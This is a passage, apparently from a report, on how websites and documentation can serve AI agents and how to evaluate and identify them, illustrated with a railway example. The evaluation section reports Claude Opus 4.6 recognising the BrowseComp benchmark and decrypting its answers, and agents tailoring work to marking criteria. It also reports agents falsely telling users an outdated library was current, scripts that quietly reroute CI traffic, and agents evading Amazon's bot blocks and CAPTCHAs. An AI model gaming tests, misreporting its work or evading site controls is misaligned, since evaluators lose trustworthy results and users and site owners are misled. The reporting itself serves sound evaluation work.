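Both camps want people to see what the agent is doing. Chrome for Developers promises that tools run visibly on the page, and Agentic AI Foundation's *Designing Websites for People and AI Agents with WebMCP* advises developers to keep the person and the agent in the same interface. The browser takes care of this in the form version, but the developer has to do it in the JavaScript version. If the railway deletes the line `showFares(fares)` from its declaration, the agent still receives every fare, but the customer sees no change on the page.

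In its October comment, the TAG shares much of WebKit's concern. It warns of a "web for agents", with sites that people can no longer use in the ordinary way. It also warns that users may be unable to find out which tools a page offers without asking the agent. Some members fear that developers will lose a reason to make their pages accessible, and they want the form version fully worked out before the JavaScript version ships.

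Supporters answer that better HTML wouldn't be enough. Yoav Weiss, who works on Shopify's deployment, asks how anyone could define HTML elements in advance for everything that shops already offer as tools, let alone other kinds of site. Idan Levin of nekuda, a company that promotes WebMCP, argues that better labels help an agent understand a page, but the agent still has to repeat the cycle of reading, clicking and waiting. HTML that also described each action's inputs, outputs and side effects would amount to a tool definition inside the page's markup.

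Farolino's best evidence comes from Apple, which makes Safari. He says that Apple's Siri operates Mac apps only through functions that their developers declare, even though Mac apps have a reputation for good accessibility. He infers that well-labelled controls were not enough for Apple's own assistant. The comparison is limited because users choose which Mac apps to install, while a browser has to handle any page they open.

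Valkhof proposes resolving the dispute by giving the tools to people too. The browser would list tools such as "Search fares" and "Buy ticket" in its toolbar and build a plain form for each from its schema, with labels, help text and autofill. Valkhof develops Polypane, a browser for web developers, whose testing panel already shows tools this way. Site owners have often neglected the attributes that make ordinary forms easy to fill in, but they would have a commercial reason to write good schemas if agents depended on them. Showing the tools would meet the TAG's objection that users can't find them. Sites could still neglect their visible pages, but a customer stuck on a bad page could use the tools instead.

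### Could stronger models manage without help?

Grigsby finds it ironic that people expect AI to become superintelligent yet want to fit the web with "training wheels" for it. If models keep improving, the railway might reasonably leave its page unchanged and wait. The TAG allows for such improvement, describing agents as slow, brittle and wasteful "at least with the current generation of models".

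The most detailed current comparison is nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), which the company carried out on 20 August. Agents made 2,352 attempts at 49 tasks on eight sites. Some had WebMCP tools, some worked from screenshots, and some read the page's structure. The table gives each agent's overall success rate, then its results on one task, booking the earliest haircut with a named stylist for a named customer. Times and costs are medians.

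| Agent | All tasks | Booking | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, WebMCP | 98% | 3/3 | 9 s | $0.012 |
| Claude, WebMCP | 98% | 6/6 | 15 s | $0.029 |
| GPT, WebMCP | 97% | 5/6 | 11 s | $0.013 |
| Browser Use, page code and screenshots | 94% | 4/6 | 52 s | $0.337 |
| GPT, screenshots | 91% | 6/6 | 44 s | $0.122 |
| Gemini, screenshots | 88% | 3/3 | 72 s | $0.070 |
| Claude, screenshots | 86% | 6/6 | 117 s | $0.388 |
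| Stagehand, accessibility tree | 84% | 3/6 | 174 s | $0.192 |

The agents that used screenshots booked the haircut in all 15 attempts. In this respect the sceptics are largely right, because leading models can already complete a multi-step booking on a page built for people. Many of these agents' failures came from two questions about the studio's list of services. Neither Claude nor GPT ever answered either question correctly from screenshots, and the two questions account for 12 of GPT's 26 failures with screenshots. Agents that read the page's structure answered them correctly in 23 of 24 attempts. One likely explanation is that the services were in a collapsed menu. If so, a redesign that kept the list visible might have helped as much as a tool, in the way Gao's Affora pages did.

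The gains in speed and cost are larger. Across all tasks, nekuda reports that WebMCP was 3 to 11 times cheaper and 3 to 4 times faster than the other methods, and that it used between a quarter and a thirteenth of the tokens. The saving grows with the length of the task, because an agent that works through the page has to read it again at every step:

| Steps in the task | Solved with WebMCP | Solved through the page | WebMCP's cost advantage |
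|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 105/105 | 92/105 | 6.0× |
| 3–5 | 80/80 | 75/80 | 7.8× |
| 6–10 | 40/40 | 35/40 | 10.4× |
| 8–15, ending in a transaction | 15/20 | 16/20 | 11.7× |

WebMCP's advantage in success rate disappeared on the four longest tasks. Agents with WebMCP solved the same three tasks in all five configurations and failed the fourth, which at least one agent using the page completed. When every model fails the same task with WebMCP, the most likely cause is a fault or gap in the site's tools, which an agent using the page can get around.

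WebMCP might do less well on the railway's site than it did in this test. The company that ran the test has an interest in the result. The test sites include open-source applications, and nekuda presumably added the tools itself, knowing the kinds of task the agents would face. The savings are also small. Even the most expensive booking cost 39 cents, which hardly matters on a €74 ticket, though it would matter to a company whose agents check thousands of fares a day.

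Researchers with no product to promote have found a similar pattern, but with older models and different interfaces. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, a study from the University of Mannheim, compared ways of using online shops with GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. On search tasks, agents with an MCP server or either of two other machine interfaces completed about 11 percentage points more than agents that read HTML, with between half and a fifth of the tokens. (A token saving of 67.6% that also circulates under WebMCP's name belongs to an unrelated design, *webMCP* (2025).)

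Better models will therefore probably weaken the reliability argument first. The cost argument should last longer, since even a perfect agent has to look at a page before it can click on it.

### What a second interface costs the railway

Chromium's developers acknowledge that sites may have to duplicate functions their buttons already provide. They hope most tools will be thin wrappers around existing code, like the call to `findFares` in the example. But according to Chrome for Developers, complex sites will probably need restructuring or extra code.

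The second problem is that the two versions can stop matching. Suppose the railway raises its cancellation fee from €5 to €10 and updates the page but not the tool. Customers who rely on an agent would then be told the old fee. Cáceres pointed to an early sign of this in a demonstration where the developer had written minimum and maximum values into a tool's description instead of the HTML, where they belonged. If the railway put a nine-passenger limit only in the tool's description, the form would accept a party of twelve but the tool would not. The form version avoids much of this because the browser generates the schema from the form, but someone still has to keep the written description up to date.

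Uneven adoption limits the benefit of declaring tools. An agent can't learn that a site has tools until it visits the page, so they won't bring the railway customers who weren't already coming. Not every agent can use the tools, either. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) cites figures from HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company, that attribute 47.6% of agents' website visits in June 2026 to Perplexity's Comet browser. The unofficial guide doesn't list Comet among the products that support WebMCP. The TAG adds that success still depends on the model, and that a small model running on the user's own computer may not understand descriptions in the site's language, such as Dutch.

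WebMCP would also depend on decisions by a few browser makers. *document.modelContext*, an entry in Web Platform DX's catalogue of web features, describes it as "very unlikely" that WebMCP will work in all major browsers in its current form. Valkhof recalls that the Payment Request API, an earlier attempt to let browsers handle checkout, never caught on because browser makers and payment companies left it unfinished. A small script from the W3C can add `document.modelContext` to browsers that lack it, but it doesn't give them an agent to call the tools.

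Le Hegaret nevertheless expects agents to keep using websites, because there are unlikely ever to be as many MCP servers. The browser already handles logins, keeps sites separate from one another, and lets the person step in. The railway will need a page that agents can operate whatever happens to WebMCP, and it can test the idea with little work by adding the two attributes to its search form. HUMAN Security's figures support starting with search, since 79% of agent visits landed on product and search pages and only 2.3% on checkout and payment pages.

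## Documentation and instruction files written for agents

Since 2024, developers have introduced several kinds of text file that give coding agents current information about a service or project, so the agents needn't rely on memory. Tests suggest that these files help mainly when they contain something the model doesn't know and can't work out from the code.

### How a coding agent comes to use a service

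Microsoft's *How AI coding agents actually use your technology* (2026) lists what the harness puts in the context window besides the developer's request: its own system prompt, details such as the operating system, project files that look relevant, descriptions of installed tools, and any instruction files it finds. The model then either starts writing or looks for more information by calling a tool, loading a skill or searching the web. Some agents look things up readily, while others rely on memory unless the developer tells them to check.

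Relying on training data causes the most trouble when the data covers an old version of an API well, because the model is then likely not to check the current documentation. Microsoft (2026) points out that an established tool may have ten years of public writing about it and its replacement only six months, so the model defaults to the old one.

The railway can change its documentation, the tools and skills it offers, and the error messages that an agent reads when its code fails, but not what a model has learned or what a harness puts in its system prompt. It can also publish an editor extension that flags deprecated calls, since agents in some editors read such warnings while they write code.

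In *Coding Agents Keep Installing the Old Version of Your Library*, Koniukhova (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini ordinary jobs with 20 software libraries that had changed in 2026, such as adding "the current" version to a small project. For the 11 libraries where an agent could install the wrong version, the agents ended up on the current one in only 32 of 66 runs. They got Video.js right in all six runs but never got Hedera or LadybugDB right. When an agent used an old version, the code usually ran without trouble and the agent told the user that it was current.

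Maintainers could have prevented some of these mistakes, such as those where the package registry still labelled the old package `latest`. Koniukhova picked libraries because they had changed, so agents presumably do better with software in general. A follow-up, *Ask in Russian, and Coding Agents Upgrade Your Library Less Than Half as Often*, reports that the language of the request also affects how often agents upgrade.

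### llms.txt and Markdown copies

Howard (2024), in */llms.txt*, proposed that websites publish a short file listing what a language model might want to read there. Jeremy Howard, of the AI lab Answer.AI, revised the format in August 2026. The railway's file could look like this:

```markdown
# Example Railway

> Sells train tickets in Belgium and Germany, on its website and through an API.

Flexible fares are refundable for a €5 fee. Fixed fares are not refundable.
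The current API version is 3. Version 2 stops working on 31 March 2027.

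## Tickets

- [Fares and refunds](/fares.md): Refund terms and fees for each fare
- [Cancelling a ticket](/cancel.md): Steps and deadlines

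## API

- [Searching and buying](/api/tickets.md): Requests, errors, idempotency keys
- [Moving from version 2](/api/migrate.md): Every call that changed

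## Optional

- [Company history](/about.md)
```

Only the title is compulsory in an `llms.txt` file. The line after it summarises the site, the next paragraph holds what a reader needs to know first, and the rest is lists of links with notes. An agent that is short of context space can skip the section named "Optional". The railway could also put a separate file at `/api/llms.txt` to cover only the pages under that path.

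The links lead to copies of the railway's pages in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. These copies leave out the menus, advertisements and scripts that add to what an agent has to process on ordinary pages. In *The /llms.txt file, v2*, Howard recommends giving each copy the address of the original page, with `.md` added to the end or replacing the existing extension. The original page can also link to its copy and to llms.txt, so an agent that arrives from a search can find both.

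Howard intends llms.txt for an agent that needs information while helping someone. By contrast, a site uses robots.txt to set out which automated access it accepts, and a sitemap to list all its pages for search engines.

Thousands of sites now publish one, according to Howard. OpenAI and Anthropic have them for their developer documentation, and the website builder Wix generates one for every site it hosts. But a site can have the file without any agent ever opening it. specification.website's *llms.txt* describes the format as an emerging convention that no major model vendor has committed to. Howard says the heaviest use is in software documentation, so agents are more likely to read the API half of the railway's file than the ticket half. The railway can check its server logs to see whether visitors request the file and then fetch the pages it lists.

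### AGENTS.md and skills

An AGENTS.md file in a project's code repository contains instructions for any coding agent that works there, such as how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source repositories with such files. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, but by September 2026 it could use AGENTS.md in projects without a CLAUDE.md, according to *The changelog reads like a bug diary, not a product story* (claudenews, 2026).

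The harness normally loads the file at the start of a session. According to KernelTalks, OpenAI's Codex first reads a global file from the developer's own settings, then at most one file in each folder from the project's root down to the folder where it is working. If two files conflict, the one closer to the working folder takes precedence.

Some agents also look for AGENTS.md without being told to. wshoffner.dev's *I Put One Example in a Prompt* describes an agent whose first command was to open the file in case it existed. In another version of the experiment, when the prompt included an example address, the agent started there instead.

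A skill is a set of instructions for a particular kind of job. The harness shows the model a short description of each skill, and the model loads the full text if the job seems to match. A railway's skill might have the description "Use when writing code that searches for, buys or cancels train tickets". *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* (Kundel and Chua, 2026) lists ways skills go wrong: the agent never loads the skill, skips a required step, or leaves stray files behind.

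| Format | Who usually writes it | When an agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| llms.txt | The railway | When it looks for information on the railway's site |
| Markdown copy | The railway | When it follows a link or tries the `.md` address |
| AGENTS.md | The travel firm | At the start of a session |
| Skill | The railway or anyone else | When the job matches the description, if the developer has installed it |

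The railway therefore has the least control over the text that agents read most reliably. It can suggest lines for the travel firm's AGENTS.md, but the firm has to add them. On blog.mastykarz.nl, Waldek Mastykarz of Microsoft cites a study of coding agents' trajectories in which 60.5% of their contact with documentation involved material made for agents, and only 1.3% involved API reference pages. The 60.5% includes working notes, so it doesn't measure how often agents read files from a service's owner.

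### Whether the files improve results

Gloaguen and colleagues tested instruction files on two sets of programming tasks. One had 300 tasks from popular projects. The other had 138 tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. Four combinations of model and coding agent attempted the tasks without a file and with a file generated by a model. In the second set, they also attempted the tasks with the developers' file.

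Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones ($p = 0.038$). Generated files raised the average cost by 20% and 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Overviews of the project's folders, which the makers of coding agents often recommend, didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner.

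Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found much the same with newer models. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 attempts without a context file and 25 of 45 with one, while Codex passed 30 of 51 without and 29 of 51 with. The near misses Khatri examined came from weak engineering, not missing facts. For example, one task required renewing a login before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after the login had failed. The study is small, and Khatri calculated that it would detect even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time.

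One file in Khatri's study did save time. It warned that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the average attempt took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. The comparison covered only five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving.

Next.js, a framework for building websites, reports much better results from an AGENTS.md file that gives agents its documentation. These are the success rates from April 2026:

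| Model | Without the file | With the file |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 50% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 46% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 64% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36% | 46% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18% | 46% |

Next.js says the second column shows the additional tests that agents passed with the documentation, so it may leave out tests that they passed only without it. Even so, the contrast with the academic studies makes sense, because those studies mostly tested files about a project whose code the agent could read, whereas the Next.js file describes an outside framework that may have changed since the model was trained. The railway's API is more like the Next.js case, because the travel firm's agent can't see the railway's code.

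Microsoft looked for such gaps before it published a skill for the SharePoint Framework (SPFx), its kit for extending the SharePoint office platform. Mastykarz (2026), in *Behind SPFx Dev Skills*, describes five runs in which an agent without the skill upgraded a project from version 1.21.1 to 1.22.2. All five projects built and ran, but the agent passed only 34 of 50 checks on whether packages were current and 38 of 85 on configuration. The agent already recognised the framework from its file names, so a skill explaining what SPFx is would have been useless. The team wrote guidance to address the gaps, and says this improved the results.

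The agent also typed the address of the release notes from memory instead of searching for it. If the railway moves its API pages, it should redirect the old addresses, or agents that remember them will reach an error page.

### What agents infer from wording and version numbers

An agent may read the right instructions and still not follow them. Upgrading a SharePoint Framework (SPFx) project requires changes to several files, and Microsoft has a command that makes them all. Microsoft's *Your agent already has a plan* (2026) reports that the agent kept editing the version numbers by hand, even after reading a tip that named the command. With a more forceful tip, it used the command in one run out of five. The team then added a warning that editing `package.json` alone "will result in build failures", and the agent used the command in all five runs.

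Microsoft's explanation is that the agent has a plan before it opens the page and treats a tip as optional unless something contradicts that plan. This is still a guess, since the comparison covers one task and very few runs, but Microsoft (2026) adds that a dozen variations had failed before the warning worked. The railway could write: "Changing the version in the address from 2 to 3 will make every purchase fail, because version 3 requires an idempotency key." Warnings like this should be true and rare, since an agent may start to ignore them if they appear on every page.

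Version numbers influence agents too. In semantic versioning, a change in the first number (1.4.2 to 2.0.0) means that existing code may break, while a change in the last number (1.4.2 to 1.4.3) is supposed to mean a harmless fix. In November 2026 Mastykarz reported an experiment in which agents received the same breaking upgrade under both labels. When the label was 2.0.0, Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked the upgrade in all 10 runs. When it was 1.4.3, the model checked in only two and often left the app broken. Across the experiment's nearly 1,000 runs, agents differed in how much attention they paid to the number.

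Sonnet's inference was reasonable, because a patch number is supposed to mean that nothing will break, and many programmers would have trusted it too. If the railway renames a field in its API and calls the change a patch, it encourages agents to skip the check that would have caught the problem.

Later that month Mastykarz tested what happens when two pages of documentation contradict each other. Agents often noticed the conflict but followed the wrong page anyway, which used extra tokens or broke the build. Like page-declared tools, llms.txt files and Markdown copies can fall out of date because they repeat facts from the main site. Generating all the versions from one source avoids this.

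### When added guidance hurts

Even accurate text can add to an agent's work and expense. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens with developer-written instruction files than without any. GPT-5.1 mini searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, even though the harness had already put it in the context window. A wshoffner.dev test compared a plain repository with an "agent-ready" one in 52 runs. Every run produced the right answer, but the agent-ready version cost about 30% more in one part of the test.

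Microsoft gives the example of a tool that returns 3,000 tokens of documentation when 200 would be enough, which can push other material out of the context window. Microsoft has also seen extensions lead agents to upgrade a project to a version nobody requested or switch programming languages mid-task.

Skills from different companies can also interfere with each other. Microsoft (2026) warns that if three skills are all described as handling "deploy", an agent may load all three, or load the wrong one and treat it as covering everything. The railway should therefore include its name in the skill's description, as in its tool names.

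The usual remedy is to shorten the files. Microsoft (2026) advises deleting rules such as "write clean, maintainable code", which a current model's training already covers, and pointing to a reliable source instead of copying it. BuidlGuidl's *Evaluating agent skills* (2026) reports that the makers of Scaffold-ETH 2, a starter kit for blockchain apps, cut their skills down considerably after 92 comparisons. Self-grading had inflated their early scores by 60 points.

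## Measuring whether agents succeed

The railway may now have rewritten its fare labels and added a search tool. To find out whether either change helps, it has to watch agents try to buy tickets, because otherwise it will hear very little about their failures.

### Why failures go unnoticed

When an agent can't get the "Buy" button on a railway's website to work, it usually just tells its user that it couldn't complete the task, and the user buys the ticket by hand or goes elsewhere. Zecchini (2026) points out in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* that this produces no support ticket and no log entry that marks the session as a failure. A human customer with the same problem may write to the railway, or at least show up in its statistics as someone who gave up at payment.

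The railway can't learn much from its analytics either, because an agent may be working in the same browser the customer was using a few minutes earlier, with the same cookies. In one of Zecchini's examples, an agent that retries a form eleven times looks like an unusually persistent person. With enough such sessions, the railway could misread its experiments and withdraw a payment page that confuses only agents.

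Sometimes an agent answers its user with information from another source. *AI Agents Struggle To Read B2B Pricing, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test in which the company Siteline had a Claude agent look up the prices of leading business products. When the agent couldn't find a price, it often turned to third-party sources. An agent that did this with train tickets might find a reseller's €85 fare and tell the traveller that there are no tickets under €80. The railway would see in its logs only that a visitor read a page and left.

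It is hard to say how common such failures are. The Fortune article *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that shopping agents failed nearly half the time in a test by the payment company Visa. In nekuda's comparison, agents that worked from screenshots failed in 9% to 14% of attempts. The tasks were different, so the railway can't infer from either figure how agents do on its own site.

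### A test for the train ticket

The railway can start the sessions itself. It sets up a copy of its site with a fixed timetable and gives an agent a customer's request, such as "Buy me a refundable ticket from Ghent to Cologne on 14 May for under €80." The agent chooses its own steps. The railway restores the site to the same starting state before each run.

After the run, a program checks the booking database. It should find exactly one new booking, for the right stations and date, at the flexible fare, with €74 charged. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for this check. Microsoft describes an evaluation in which about two in three failed runs looked complete from the signals that a transcript or tool log can show. The databases showed what had gone wrong:

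| What the final database showed | Share of failed runs | Equivalent for the railway |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference from the expected result | 98.95% | Any of the faults below |
| A wrong value in a field | 77.61% | The €59 fare instead of the €74 one |
| A change nobody asked for | 43.30% | A second ticket |
| A required change missing | 25.36% | No ticket |

The last three rows overlap because one run can have several faults. Answering a question such as "What does it cost to cancel?" doesn't change the database, so the program has to compare the agent's answer with the real fee.

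The railway should count a run as a success only if every check passes, because an average score can be high even when many purchases are wrong. On Odysseys2, a set of 100 long web tasks that Carnegie Mellon University and Browser Use released in October 2026, the best agent scored an average of 84.6% on the tasks' requirements but fully completed only 47 tasks, according to the evaluation company Future AGI. An agent that gets the stations, date and passenger right but buys the fixed fare meets most of the requirements, but leaves the traveller with a ticket that can't be refunded.

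To test a change, the railway runs the same tasks on the old and new versions of its site and keeps everything else the same. Microsoft's *How to measure AI agent extension effectiveness* (2026) recommends this comparison for coding agents. It also recommends recording the resources agents use as well as whether they succeed, since a change that improves results may also raise the number of turns from three to seven. If agents already succeed 90% of the time on the old site, the railway needs to fix only a few unusual cases, and a complete redesign would probably be a waste.

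A test can't show whether agents would choose a tool on their own if the request names it, as in "use `search_fares`".

A company can test a change to its documentation before publishing it. While working on the warning in its SharePoint Framework release notes, Microsoft intercepted the agent's requests for the live page and returned an edited copy. This let the team drop a failed idea within minutes instead of days.

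Results from one model may not apply to another, as the large gap between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 on screenshots showed. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026) advises starting with three to five common tasks and the model and harness that most users have. If the railway tests five tasks with three models on two versions of its site, and runs each combination five times, it will need 150 runs. Booking a haircut from screenshots cost 7 to 39 cents in nekuda's tests, so at those prices the runs would cost about $11 to $58 in total.

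### How many runs are enough

The same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If its true failure rate is $f$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that $n$ clean runs still allow, at 95% confidence:

$$f_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
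| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An agent that fails one customer in nine could still pass all 25 runs. Microsoft says five runs are usually enough to see whether a scenario reliably passes, which seems too few for a task that spends someone's money. At nekuda's prices, even 299 bookings would cost at most about $116.

Five runs of each version can be enough to compare them when the difference is large. In one of Microsoft's examples, agents succeed in all five runs with a change and in only one of five without it. If those six successes were spread at random across the ten runs, all five runs with the change would succeed only one time in 42. Three successes against two is much weaker evidence, because randomly spreading five successes would give the new version three or more of them half the time. In such cases, Microsoft suggests running a few more or accepting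 that the effect is small.

The formula also assumes that nothing changes between runs. Model providers and harness makers update their products often, so Microsoft tells developers to record the model and harness versions for every run. If the same scenario passes 90% of the time on Monday and 50% on Friday, something in the environment has probably changed.

An agent that usually succeeds on a single attempt is also less likely to succeed every time a customer relies on it. If an agent buys a commuter's ticket correctly 90% of the time, it will get all five tickets right in a working week only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. Developers write the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed as pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds as pass@k. For the same agent, pass@5 is 99.999%. That number is useful to a programmer who can ask for five drafts and keep one that works, but not to a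 commuter who needs every ticket to be right. Vercel's *Agents are users, so your software needs evals* includes choosing between the two measures in its guide to testing.

### Merj's study

Zecchini reports a larger set of tests of this kind. He is research director at Merj, a website consultancy, which therefore has a commercial interest in the subject. Starting in November 2025, Merj ran several models repeatedly through 100 purpose-built tests and then on live pages. It recorded what each agent did, whether the intended change took place, and where the sequence of steps failed.

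In one test, Merj gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels and asked agents to save a document. One agent clicked "Cancel" first in all 25 runs. By the formula above, that agent would make the same mistake on that page at least 89% of the time, so bad luck can't explain the result. The agent presumably relied on the ARIA labels rather than the visible text. Because Merj mislabelled the buttons on purpose, the result doesn't show how often agents fail on ordinary pages.

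Zecchini concludes that many commercially important failures come from faults in structure, names, states and feedback, which accessibility work already addresses. Gao's repair experiment partly supports this. Zecchini also warns that the findings apply to particular model versions, so a scenario that failed in December may pass now, and a new model may fail in a different one.

The article also concludes that a company can't learn from public benchmarks or readiness scanners whether agents can complete its most important tasks, and must run tests on its own site to find out. This conclusion benefits the company behind the article, which runs such tests, but a closer look at the scanners supports it.

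### What a scanner can and can't show

Scanners such as Lighthouse inspect a site without giving an agent a task. Chrome for Developers explains that Lighthouse's Agentic Browsing category reports the fraction of checks a page passes, instead of its usual score from 0 to 100, because the standards are still emerging. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* describes a scanner that checks for robots.txt and other standards and supplies a prompt that a coding agent can use to fix each failed check. Netlify has its own score, AXIS, and Gao's Affora includes checks that a program can run.

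| Test | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| Lighthouse's Agentic Browsing category | Controls have names and valid roles, the layout stays still, any WebMCP tools are valid, and an llms.txt file exists |
| Cloudflare's Agent Readiness score | The site supports the standards on Cloudflare's list |
| Task test | A particular agent completed a particular task on this site, as often as the runs show |

Scans of an unchanged page can give different results. For example, if the railway's script registers `search_fares` after Lighthouse has taken its snapshot, the tool may be missing from the report.

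*Your Store Is 'Agent-Ready' By Default, We Tested 122 Shopify Stores* (Hunt, 2026) found that agents could build a checkout in shops labelled "agent-ready" but couldn't answer basic questions about delivery or cancellation. This would be risky at the railway, where an agent that can pay but can't find the refund terms may buy the €59 fare.

Scanners are still worth using because they are cheap and need no model. *Agentic readiness for brands*, by SALT.agency, a search marketing agency that sells audits, suggests running Lighthouse on each step from search to checkout and then repeating the steps with a screen reader. If a button loses its name in a new release, a scan can catch the problem before an agent gets stuck on it in a paid test run. The railway can run its task tests less often. Microsoft sees no point in running such tests daily if nobody can look into a problem until the following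 week.

### How a test can mislead

An agent may find the answers to a public test on the web. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that the test's answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, which can appear in an agent's search results during the test. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 also recognised the test and decrypted its answers. The railway can avoid most of this by keeping its tasks private and changing the dates and fares. It should also keep its marking criteria out of the request. Microsoft has seen teams put both in the same prompt, which lets the agent adjust its work to the criteria.

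The test environment can give hints too. Microsoft (2026) notes that the harness puts the name of the working folder in the system prompt, and gives the example `/home/azureuser/test-workspace/poc-api`. An agent could infer that the developer prefers Microsoft's cloud service, that the job is a test, and that a rough proof of concept ("poc") will do. Mastykarz has since studied whether the word "eval" in a folder's name changes what agents do. Such an effect is plausible, since a version label alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked an upgrade. On the railway's test site, a web address beginning with "staging" or a passenger called "Test User" might have a similar effect.

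Replacing real services with imitations can also change an agent's behaviour. Coding agents often upload their work to GitHub, a website that stores shared code. When Mastykarz replaced GitHub with a local copy of the repository's remote, agents still uploaded code correctly when asked, but unprompted uploads fell by 11 percentage points. Tests using the copy would therefore underestimate how often agents upload code without being asked. A dummy payment page that accepts every card also won't show what an agent does when the bank asks the customer for approval. The railway could add a few real purchases to its tests and cancel them for €5 each.

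For work that a simple program can't check, developers often use a second language model as a judge, and the scores it gives depend heavily on its instructions. Future AGI reports that when two judges graded the same saved attempts by 14 agents, the agents' average scores ranged from 77 to 96 with the original Odysseys judge and from 2 to 85 with the other.

A judge may also have the same knowledge gaps as the model it judges. If both lack information about the railway's current API, the judge can approve code that calls the old one. Microsoft therefore wants each criterion to state what counts as a pass, what counts as a fail, and when to skip the check. "Uses proper error handling" is too vague because two people would apply it differently. Microsoft then advises developers to compare the judge's verdicts with their own on five to ten real outputs. It lost a week of data because one judge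 couldn't compare version numbers reliably, and another week because a judge made mistakes adding up scores. It now uses ordinary code for both tasks.

Simple checks can pass when the agent has failed. A search for a product's name will match a comment such as "TODO: add railway booking", even if the agent hasn't done the work yet. Microsoft has also seen projects pass more than 90% of checks on their code and then fail to compile. Anthropic's *Test plugins with evals* describes a command that runs tasks with and without a Claude Code plugin and compares the results. The command can check whether the agent called a particular tool. An agent that called `railway_buy_ticket` for the wrong fare would pass that check, so the railway would still need to look at the booking.

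### Reading the trajectory

An agent can reach a correct final state by a bad method. In November 2026 Mastykarz described five runs in which an agent wrote a working script and the scores showed no problems. The trajectories, the full records of what the agent had read and done, showed that in every run it had searched the raw bytes of a compiled program file for the names of some plugins, which suggests that the names were hard to find in the documentation. Three of the scripts would also have quietly rerouted the network traffic of a CI runner, a machine that builds and tests code automatically, which could have caused trouble for anyone who used them.

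For the train ticket, a trajectory shows whether the agent opened the refund conditions or guessed from the word "Flexible". The agent makes the same €74 booking either way, but the guess would be wrong for a railway whose flexible fares allow changes but not refunds. A trajectory also shows where an unsuccessful agent got stuck. In the evaluation with the misleading logs, 79.9% of failures on average involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an empty search result that the agent didn't recover from. Microsoft cautions that these failure labels describe what the record shows, which may not be the root cause.

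Reading every trajectory takes a lot of time, so researchers are trying to automate it. *Willful Disobedience*, from Microsoft Research, presents AgentPex, an AI tool that looks for unsafe tool use and violations of instructions that checking only the outcome can miss. As with any AI judge, its verdicts need to be compared with human ones. Developers could do this using the 115 hand-annotated failed trajectories that Microsoft Research has also released.

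## Identifying agents and limiting what they may do

An agent that buys a train ticket in a customer's logged-in browser looks to the railway much like the customer. Its requests carry the same session cookie, a short piece of text that identifies the logged-in user. A thief who has copied the cookie also looks like that customer, and a scraper that opens an account to collect fares for a rival looks like a new one. The railway loses a sale if it blocks everything that seems automated, but it may sell tickets to the thief if it doesn't block anything.

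### Why the old signals fail

The oldest signal is a site's robots.txt file, but programs can choose whether to obey it. Google and Perplexity tell site owners that the programs the two companies use to fetch pages at a user's request generally ignore the file, because a person asked for the page. In August 2025, Amazon used its robots.txt to restrict programs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land. A year later, people could still send Meta's new assistant, Muse, to shop on Amazon until Amazon put up a technical block.

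Programs also name themselves in each request with a user-agent string, a line of text that anyone can copy. An agent that drives Chrome normally sends Chrome's string. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that Perplexity chose not to send a string that would show when a customer had switched on the agent in its Comet browser. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon complains that Muse does the same.

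Amazon blocked Muse anyway, so it must have recognised the agent by something else, perhaps its network addresses or its behaviour on the page. This kind of detection has to be updated constantly. According to PPC Land, Amazon alleges that it blocked Comet's agent from customer accounts on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released, within 24 hours, a version that evaded the block.

CAPTCHAs are no more dependable. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) used image-recognition software to solve every picture puzzle they were given by Google's widely used CAPTCHA. They also found that Google's system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to identify humans, and an agent working in the customer's own browser inherits both. General-purpose agents have had more trouble. CAPTCHAs were one of three recurring obstacles for the agents that Anupam and colleagues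 tested in 2025, though the model o4-mini tried more ways around them than the others did. A CAPTCHA may therefore stop a customer's agent but let through a scraper with a purpose-built solver. If the agent asks its user to solve the puzzle, the railway learns only that a person was there at that moment.

### Signing requests with Web Bot Auth

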